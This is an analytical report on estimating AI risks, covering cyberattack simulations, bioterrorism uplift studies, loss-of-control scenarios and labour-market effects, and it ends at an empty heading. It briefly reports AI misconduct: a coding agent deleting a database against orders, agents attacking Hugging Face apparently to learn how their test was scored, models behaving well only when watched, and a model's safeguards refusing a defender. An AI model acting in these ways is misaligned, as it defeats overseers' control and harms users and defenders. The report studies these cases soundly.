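Agent-based models and related simulations can include far more participants than an in-person exercise. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York simulated a cyberattack on the US payments system. The agents are banks, and the simulation uses data on real payments between them. In the main scenario, attackers stop one large bank from sending payments, but it continues to receive them. Another bank counts as impaired if its reserves fall far below their usual level.

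"Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System: A Pre-Mortem Analysis" estimates that a cyberattack on any of the five most active U.S. banks would impair 38% of the payments network on average. If banks reacted to the uncertainty by holding on to their cash, the payments that fail to go through could exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP. This would not mean an economic loss of that size, because banks could make many of the payments later.

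A much smaller model with invented figures shows why holding on to cash makes such a difference. Four banks each start the day with $2 billion. Every hour, each bank sends $0.5 billion to each of the other three, so in a normal hour its cash does not change. The rules are:

1. Attackers disable Bank A at the start of the day. It can receive payments but not send them.
2. Bank B is cautious. It stops sending payments for the rest of the day once its cash has fallen to $1.5 billion.
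3. Banks C and D continue until their cash has fallen to $0.5 billion.

The table shows each bank's cash at the end of the hour and the total that all the banks sent, in billions of dollars.

| | A | B | C | D | Payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | |
| Hour 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Hour 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Hour 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

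In three normal hours, the banks would send $18 billion. If Bank B followed the same rule as C and D, the attack would reduce this to $13.5 billion, and all the missing payments would be Bank A's. Because Bank B is more cautious, the total falls to $7.5 billion. Bank B ends with more cash than it started with, while C and D run short and stop paying too.

Some participants in the Bank of England's test made a similar choice when they decided not to process any payments. Their reasons differed, but the effect on other banks could be much the same. The model estimates how far the damage might spread, which a workshop cannot do.

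But the result depends heavily on the rules. If Bank B stopped at $1.4 billion instead of $1.5 billion, it would pay for one more hour, and the three-hour total would rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. Real banks do not publish the level at which they would stop paying, and may not have chosen one. A modeller can estimate it from past behaviour, but a bank's managers may behave differently during an attack than on ordinary days.

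### Language models as players

Language models could make war games cheaper. Researchers could run a game a thousand times with models playing the ministers and bankers, changing one condition at a time. The results would be useful only if the models behaved as people do.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models playing the same roles in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed in many individual decisions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the imaginary players were unnaturally harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

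The models in that study are now more than two years old, and newer ones may imitate people better. But when Murray and colleagues had a late-2025 model imitate experts, the simulated experts also agreed with each other more than real ones did. This is a serious drawback in an exercise meant to reveal misunderstandings. If simulated banks calmly coordinated their disconnections, the exercise would miss most of what the Bank of England learned.

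Language models may be more suitable for playing the attacker, because some real attackers will be AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites recent incidents as evidence that such agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. Using an agent as the attacker in a war game, within a sealed network, would at least replace a person's guess about its behaviour with an example of it, though only from one agent in one setting.

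### What the designers put in

An exercise's designers decide much of what it can show. The ECB assumed that every preventive measure had failed, so its test could not show whether those measures would work. If the G7's designers write a scenario in which AI moves faster than officials can meet, the officials will probably conclude that they need to meet faster. A dramatic exercise, like a detailed story, may also make the attack it depicts seem more likely than it is.

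Mackinnon and Benjamin advise that a test may need to assume that some controls fail, such as the first backup, because otherwise the participants would learn little. They also list ways to make a scenario more or less severe, such as changing how long the disruption lasts, what time of day it begins or how many firms it affects. Varying these conditions shows which conclusions depend on the designers' choices, without requiring a completely new test.

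Exercises can reveal problems that nobody wrote into the script. In the Bank of England's exercise, the scenario specified damaged settlement data, and it emerged that participants mistakenly believed fairness rules prevented them from putting urgent payments first. An analyst could have added this misunderstanding to a Bayesian network only after learning that it existed. Coordination failures are often like this, because each organisation has a sensible plan and the conflict appears only when they use their plans together.

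This is a strong reason to run exercises, but their results can't be used as probabilities. If three out of ten teams fail to contain a simulated attack, it doesn't follow that the chance of failure in a real attack is 30%. The teams may be unusually well prepared, since they often volunteer, and they know no real money is at stake. Some will be more careful because a regulator is watching.

Exercises can make other numbers in a risk estimate more accurate, especially the damage from a successful attack. Suppose a bank's manual allows two days to restore its payments system, and each day of disruption costs $10 million. In a practical test, the staff take six days. The estimated damage per attack rises from $20 million to $60 million, and the expected annual loss triples even though the estimated frequency of successful attacks hasn't changed.

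## Biological, loss-of-control and labour-market scenarios

Murray and colleagues developed their step-by-step method using cyberattacks, but they also intend it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. Whether it will work for these risks depends on whether they meet the same four conditions as ransomware.

A ransomware attack has an initiating event that analysts can count, which is a criminal group's attempt to break into a firm. It also has a baseline, because criminals attacked firms before they had AI. Its steps are separable, so experts can estimate them one at a time, and its harm can be measured in dollars. Analysts need an initiating event to put a frequency into the risk equation and a baseline to calculate how much AI adds to the risk.

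| | Biological attack | Loss of control | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Someone sets out to make a pathogen | An AI system exceeds its instructions, perhaps unnoticed | None, because firms adopt AI gradually |
| Baseline without AI | Very few past cases | Zero | An economy that nobody can observe |
| Separable steps | Yes | Partly, because the system may choose its own route | No, because the effects feed back on each other |
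| Countable harm | Deaths | Dollars or deaths, usually by analogy | Jobs and wages, with gains as well as losses |

### Epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one narrow scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Its six parameters are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make such a virus, the effect of police and other defences, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

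Righetti then supposes that AI can coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan the attack. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the share who could make the virus rises from 1% to 11%, and the share who would try doubles. The expected number of capable people who try therefore rises 22-fold in this group. Among biologists with doctorates, who need less help, that number only doubles. Overall, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each.

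The estimates are very uncertain, with overlapping 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central figures, 0.1% and 0.6%.

History does little to narrow these ranges. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. If the chance of an epidemic were 0.15% a year, there would be a 93% chance of having none in 50 years. At 1% a year, that chance would still be 61%. Fifty years without an epidemic is good evidence only against much higher figures, such as 6% a year.

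### What forecasters expected

With so few cases, researchers have relied on expert estimates. The largest such study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered first unconditionally and then under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The table shows the specialists' median answers to some of the questions.

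| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The specialists thought these would remove about 90% of the increase.

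In the table, the specialists gave a slightly lower risk if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus than if an AI got a high test score. This is odd, because the first would be a far more drastic change. They may have assumed that an AI with that score would help trained biologists too. They may also have treated both assumptions as rough descriptions of an AI that is very good at biology, in which case the precise figures mean little.

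Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the virologists in April 2025.

### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners do the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

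The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions for reaching them. The main measure was success at three tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

Nine people completed all three, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

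Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% of participants grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had registered in advance.

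The models were least helpful with assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. By contrast, Scale Labs reported that on computer-based tasks, beginners with AI consistently did better than beginners with only the internet, and sometimes better than trained experts. It ran that study with SecureBio and two universities.

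A real attacker would have a harder job in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get help from others or use a newer model. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### How both findings can stand

The specialists estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if AI reached certain capability levels, while Hong and colleagues measured how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners with part of the work. Because the trial could not reliably detect a doubling, its results are compatible with a real increase in risk, and later models may help more.

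Laboratory skill is also only one factor in the risk of an epidemic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk. The smaller increase in risk is plausible because their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which beginners' skills would hardly affect.

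The same forecasters had predicted the real trial's results badly. Their median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. When 65 forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

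The trial casts doubt on the figure of 1.5%, which was the specialists' estimate if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. o3 had already done so and was among the models the beginners could use, yet the beginners completed the three tasks no more often than the people without AI. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also started from 0.3%, the earlier study's figure without any assumption about AI, although o3 had passed the test months before. The test is weak evidence of what beginners can do in a laboratory, but it may still be a warning about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

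### When the AI system is the actor

The European code of practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report defines it more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a coding system that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. This could count as loss of control under the code's definition but not under the report's.

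Without AI, the risk of losing control of an AI system is zero. An analyst therefore cannot divide the risk with AI by the risk without it, but could compare a new model with the previous one, or the same model with and without permission to run commands on a network.

The risk equation also needs different inputs. Suppose that companies run a million copies of an AI agent, each copy takes 1,000 important actions a year, and one action in a million exceeds the agent's instructions. The copies would together take 1,000 unauthorised actions a year. If people or automatic controls stop 99.9% of these before they cause serious damage, one serious incident a year remains.

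This calculation is less trustworthy than the similar one for ransomware. The copies share the same flaws, so a fault that is rare on average could appear in thousands of them on the same day. A system that can tell when someone is watching may also behave well in every test, which would make the measured rate far too low. AI agents broke into a real company's systems in 2026, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate. Stix and colleagues add that people may be unable to say, even afterwards, when they lost control, which makes initiating events hard to count.

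### Putting a price on lost control

Stix and colleagues sort published scenarios by severity, measured in money, but do not estimate their probabilities. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome clearly enough to price. The table shows some of the results.

| Published scenario | Basis for the price | Price |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals money to bribe people | The "billions of dollars" in the original text | $3 billion |
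| AI email assistants make people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if 1% more American adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year |
| A security system locks administrators out of US infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| An AI system helps terrorists start a pandemic | The economic cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| An AI system releases a very lethal virus | 25% to 35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 per life | $120 trillion |
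| Humanity dies out | The average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate based on $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion |

The cost estimate for the infrastructure scenario depends heavily on Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. Stix and colleagues put the hurricane's damage at $90 billion, or 87% of the island's annual GDP. They apply the same percentage to US GDP of $29.18 trillion and get $25.4 trillion. They chose Maria because it closed ports, disrupted hospitals and cut off electricity for months, as the AI system does in the scenario.

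These similarities concern services that stopped working. But the damage from a hurricane also includes wrecked houses, roads and power lines. An AI system that locks administrators out leaves most such property intact. If the lockout halved American output for three months, the loss would be about $3.6 trillion. The country would have to stop 87% of its production for a whole year to lose $25.4 trillion in output.

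The estimate also depends on the scaling method. Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so Maria cost roughly $27,000 per person. Multiplying that by 340 million Americans gives about $9 trillion, not the higher estimate of $25 trillion. Stix and colleagues' lower figure, from Hurricane Sandy, is $1.28 trillion, and their $13.3 trillion is the midpoint between the two hurricanes. When two estimates differ by a factor of 20, the higher one almost entirely determines an ordinary average. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is $5.7 trillion.

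The prices of the two pandemics are hard to compare because one is the economic cost of Covid-19 and the other is based on a value per death. At $50,000 per death, 20 million deaths in a pandemic like Covid-19 would come to only $1 trillion. The more lethal pandemic would then be 120 times as bad, whereas the published prices make it about eight times as bad. At Righetti's $8 million per death, the more lethal pandemic would cost roughly $20,000 trillion, far more than the price Stix and colleagues give for human extinction.

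These problems matter less for the estimates' original purpose, which was to separate minor "deviations" from serious loss of control. The dividing line is $1.4 billion, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The infrastructure scenario would stay above that line even if its estimated cost were a thousand times lower. The estimates for the stolen billions and the anxious email users are much closer to it. But using the $13.3 trillion figure in a risk equation would make every later result depend on the hurricane comparison.

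### Job losses without an event

Suppose a wholesaler with forty employees starts using AI to process orders. When a clerk retires, the manager doesn't replace her. The firm has dismissed nobody, and no record shows that AI removed a job. Thousands of other firms do the same over several years. School leavers find fewer openings and spend less, but goods also become cheaper, and some of the savings pay for new jobs elsewhere.

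Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", and they give labour-market disruption as an example. No single event starts such disruption, so there are no attempts to count. The steps also affect each other, since job losses reduce spending, which can lead firms to cut more jobs. The baseline would be the same economy without AI, including the same interest rates, trade policy and working habits, which nobody can observe.

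Economists instead often begin with exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses thousands of workers' evaluations of how well AI performs realistic tasks from the labour market. The evaluations fit a "rising tide" better than "crashing waves", in which AI does well on short tasks and much worse on long ones, so particular kinds of work could become automatable quite suddenly. The paper concludes that governments still have time to prepare. Its projections assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, which the paper treats as an upper bound. Even a highly exposed occupation may lose no jobs if firms are slow to adopt AI or if lower prices bring in more customers.

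Macroeconomic scenarios deal with these reactions. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a "displacement spiral" that could push an economy into a severe contraction. The claim is conditional on three things: AI improves quickly, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little income. In the model, the cost of using AI for a task falls exponentially:

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−gt)

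If g is 0.7, the cost halves every year. The outcome also depends on how fast firms adopt AI, which is a separate parameter. If they adopt it slowly, institutions have time to adjust and the spiral may never begin. A finance ministry could use such a model as a stress test, but the model doesn't estimate the probability that the three conditions will hold.

Published growth scenarios differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five of them. In one, from Goldman Sachs, widespread adoption raises annual global output by 7% over ten years. In another, from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% a year or more, which would make the economy almost 14 times as large after a decade.

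*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that new jobs may also appear later than losses, so early data could make the final effect look worse than it will be. The paper's main regression estimate of the total effect is −3.46 (standard error 9.77), which changes to +28.79 (standard error 39.78) when every industry is given equal weight. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the data do not yet show whether the total effect is positive or negative. The paper's simulations of later years use chosen values for several important inputs, and it describes them as scenarios, "not estimated confidence intervals".

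### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns early-career workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The pattern appears where firms use AI to automate work but not where they use it to assist workers, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

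Remote work is a competing explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Junior hiring fell in occupations with high exposure to AI, but people can do many of these jobs from home. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

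Timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The newsletter also suggests that the two explanations may be connected, because remote work turned routine office tasks into separate digital assignments, which are easier to hand to an AI system. If so, some of the harm that statisticians attribute to remote work could later come from AI.

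Remote work is the better-supported explanation for the start of the decline. The case is less clear for 2026, because Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Occupations where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ are the most informative. AI can do much of a receptionist's work, for example, but a receptionist usually has to be in the building. If junior hiring falls in many such jobs, remote work will be a poor explanation.

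## Checking scenarios against what happens

A scenario can be good in three ways. It is plausible if each step could lead to the next. Its probability is calibrated if events given the same probability happen about that often. For example, about ten of every 100 events given a 10% chance should occur. It is useful if it helps someone make a better decision.

A scenario can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose an analyst gives the attack on the wholesaler with forty employees a 50% chance each year, when only about one in twenty similar firms suffers such an attack annually. The attack is plausible, but the probability is badly calibrated. An insurer might instead know the correct rate from its records but believe that criminals get in with stolen passwords, when they actually use flaws in ordering software. It would charge the right premiums but give its customers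 bad advice about preventing attacks.

How accurate a risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose better backups cost $2,000 a year and would turn a three-week closure costing $300,000 into a two-day closure costing $20,000. They are worth buying if the chance of the long closure is above about 0.7% a year ($2,000 ÷ $280,000). If the true chance is 1.4%, estimates of 14% and 0.14% are both wrong by a factor of ten, but only the lower one would lead a manager to the wrong decision. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two risk models can differ widely on annual damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

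### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, and his team examined two American reactors in detail. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most such accidents would kill few people or none. A summary for the public compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from air crashes, dam failures and meteorites.

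Critics doubted that anyone could know such small probabilities so precisely. In 1977, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported the next year. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team had little data on some failures, had made statistical mistakes and had struggled with common causes, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. The reviewers also thought that the summary described the full report poorly and had been misused in public debate. They still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more.

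In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It did not reject the fault trees and event trees.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

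The accident supported one of the study's main conclusions, that small leaks, minor breakdowns and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks.

The accident at Three Mile Island did not confirm the study's estimate of how often a core would melt. By then, American commercial reactors had run for a total of roughly 400 reactor-years. At one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was only 2%. At the study's upper limit, about one per 3,300 reactor-years, it was 11%. Either the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low, and one accident could not show which. The comparison is also inexact, because only part of the core melted and the reactor's design differed from the two in the study. Rasmussen's team had also thought mainly about operators who fail to act,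 but the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by acting.

The study had also not been very useful by 1979, because too few people had acted on its conclusion about small leaks. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and no clear warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The NRC relied on this kind of analysis much more after the accident.

### An espionage campaign

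Murray and colleagues published their nine cyberattack scenarios in December 2025, a month after Anthropic reported a real espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI. Comparing the scenarios with that campaign can therefore test whether they covered this kind of attack, but not whether they predicted it.

Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that a "small number" of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It blamed a group backed by the Chinese government. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) reports that independent agencies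 had not confirmed this and that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called it "unfounded speculation".

The scenario about espionage by a leading state included the main steps of the real campaign, from getting into a network to copying data out. In the scenario AI helped human hackers, but in the real campaign people stepped in only a handful of times per attack. The language model used in place of experts had also estimated that AI would reduce the risk from this kind of espionage. The campaign is some evidence against that estimate, since a capable group evidently thought AI was worth using. It doesn't disprove the estimate, because nobody knows how many of the 30 attacks the hackers would have completed without AI. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords.

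*China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (BNO News, 2025) notes that Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot estimate the losses. The number of successful attacks is also easy to get wrong. Fox Business wrote in its subheading that 30 organisations were infiltrated, but its article reports that only a few attempts succeeded, so a database compiled from headlines would have included far too many break-ins.

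### An attack without an attacker

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the nine scenarios badly, because the attackers were OpenAI's agents. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how their cyber test was scored. Because no criminal group or state was involved, the number of threat actors in the risk equation would be zero, and so would the expected loss.

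The scenarios also missed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a closed model, which its developer offers only as a service, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. The company then fended off the attack with help from GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An analyst who counts safeguards only as an obstacle to attackers will therefore overestimate how much they reduce risk. Forlini gives no figure for Hugging Face's losses.

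### The attacks of autumn 2026

Starting on 25 September 2026, a single Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to try to break into more than 1,200 websites. In about three weeks, the hacker broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that the hacker had spent about $5,000 on AI, or $50 per break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that the figure is unconfirmed and that it is hard to tell which models the hacker used.

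The scenarios include breaking in through a public website, but this hacker made far more attempts than their baseline assumes. For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues assumed 200 attempts per group per year, and the hacker made six times as many in three weeks. The number of attempts was not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios, so the estimates may have been too low on this point. The two attempt counts are not fully comparable, though, because breaking into a website is much less work than shutting down a company and collecting a ransom.

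The documented losses are small too. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. The $50 is the attacker's cost and doesn't measure the victims' losses. Forlini reports that in another attack by AI agents that October, intruders got into the accounts of 1.4% of users of the coding platform OpenCode, and some of those users lost as much as $1,700.

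The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost far more when thieves took $6.3 billion on 29 October. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). That leaves about $3.45 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, North Korea rejected the claim, and Binance said it was repaying its customers, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026).

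Murray and colleagues' scenarios include deceiving staff and using stolen login details, both of which occurred in the Binance theft. The scenarios do not include misuse of the victim's own AI tool, which helped the thieves move from one employee's computer to others. Whether the theft counts as "AI-enabled" depends on the definition. The published accounts do not establish whether the thieves would have failed without the tool, so the share of the $6.3 billion due to AI uplift is unknown.

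The Block also reports that Binance stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. The average theft across all 58 attacks was about $109 million, but a study of only the attacks up to 28 October would have found an average of zero. Average damage is this hard to check when losses have a heavy tail, because the average can depend almost entirely on whether the period studied includes the one enormous loss.

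Hackers also took control of refrigerators in European supermarkets and heated them until the food spoiled. They hit more than 500 French stores on 11 and 12 October, according to Chandrashekar's *Europe Supermarket Fridge Cyberattack*, and the head of the Intermarché chain put the cost at tens of millions of euros in one day. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that a second wave reached at least six countries on 2 November and cost millions. Two of the nine scenarios involve sabotaging machinery, but both assume that a highly skilled group attacks a single facility. In the real attacks, hundreds of shops depended on the same ageing equipment, and many had protected it with weak passwords or none.

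These losses probably belong in the baseline. A director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that "this wasn't an AI attack", and a security executive pointed out that the methods did not require AI. Some press reports nevertheless list the refrigerators as a sign of a wave of AI-assisted attacks. HeadTopics' *AI-driven cyber threats surge as companies boost defenses* (2026), an AI-edited version of a Reuters story, does this and also includes an October hack that cost the grocer Ahold Delhaize more than €200 million in sales, without evidence that the attackers used AI. An analyst who added up such lists would overestimate uplift.

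Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most reported sharp increases in break-ins, many between 30% and 100%, though some compared the month with October 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. Sophos and Huntress reported no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7 reported 41% more, but no increase in severe ones. If Rapid7's experience is typical, AI has so far increased the number of attacks more than the damage from each. But the firms' customers are not a random sample of victims, and most of the firms gain business when people worry about attacks.

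The survey also found a link between the number of attacks and the damage per attack, which the risk equation treats as unrelated. On 29 October, the security company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Victims that cannot get help take longer to recover, so each attack can do more damage when the number of attacks rises.

### Why the records fall short

The ransomware baseline should be the easiest part of Murray and colleagues' work to check. It implies 128 successful attacks a year. If that average were right and the attacks were independent, the count would rarely fall below 105 or rise above 151. But the researchers' range of 1 to 40 groups would give between 13 and 512 successful attacks, so a count of 400 would show that the central estimate was wrong and still fall within the range.

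Nobody has such a count, because criminals do not publish their failures and a firm whose defences work may never notice that someone tried to get in. Binance's count of 57 failed attacks is a rare exception, but it includes only the attacks the company detected. Without data on failed attempts, an analyst cannot tell a rise in attempts from a rise in the success rate.

Evidence that attackers used AI is just as scarce. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm it. Fagerland knew what the hacker's agents were doing only because the hacker had left the software controlling them open to the internet. Otherwise, the break-ins might have looked like ones carried out without AI.

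Some forecasts are almost impossible to check because they depend on whether attackers used AI. Chandrashekar reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers an AI-powered ransomware attack on key infrastructure likely by 2028. If criminals shut down a water company in 2027 and nobody can establish whether they used AI, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. It would also need to give a probability instead of "likely" before anyone could test its calibration.

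Forecasts can also change the outcome. Security researchers counted nearly 5,000 Danfoss refrigeration systems exposed online in the week before the November attacks, and another firm counted nearly 1,000 afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. The two firms may have counted differently, but if shops did disconnect their systems because they expected a third wave, they made one less likely. British officials also worked through the night to warn organisations with exposed equipment. If British shops escape a later attack, it will be hard to tell whether the warnings protected them or the hackers had no interest in attacking them.

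Warnings do not always have this effect. HeadTopics reports that the security company Claroty described weaknesses in refrigeration controllers in August, two months before the first attacks. Forecasters can allow for both possibilities by giving conditional estimates, such as one probability if most shops disconnect their systems and another if few do.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a model in parts when nobody can check its overall estimate. Researchers can run a randomised trial of one step, such as beginners trying to break into a test system with and without AI, and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step before adding the new data to the model. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusions change. If the same factor always contributes most to the risk, the model is consistent, though it could still be wrong.

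### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts about losses, because a test can clearly confirm or refute them within a year or two. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a rapid path to AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. In early 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. Although they graded their own work, the predictions were specific enough for other people to check.

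Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists estimated 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved this in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

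Experts who underestimate what AI will be able to do do not necessarily underestimate harm, because they can also overestimate how much AI will help people. Forecasters expected AI to more than double beginners' success rate in the laboratory trial, but the trial found no such effect. The two errors partly cancel in a risk estimate, but nobody has enough results to know which is larger.

### Whether an unchecked number is worse than none

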